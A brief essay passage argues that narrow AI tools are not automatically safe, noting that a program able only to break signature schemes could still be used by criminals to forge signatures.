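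Narrowness alone doesn't make a tool safe. A program that could only break signature schemes would lack the generality that worries Aguirre, but a criminal could still use it to forge signatures.
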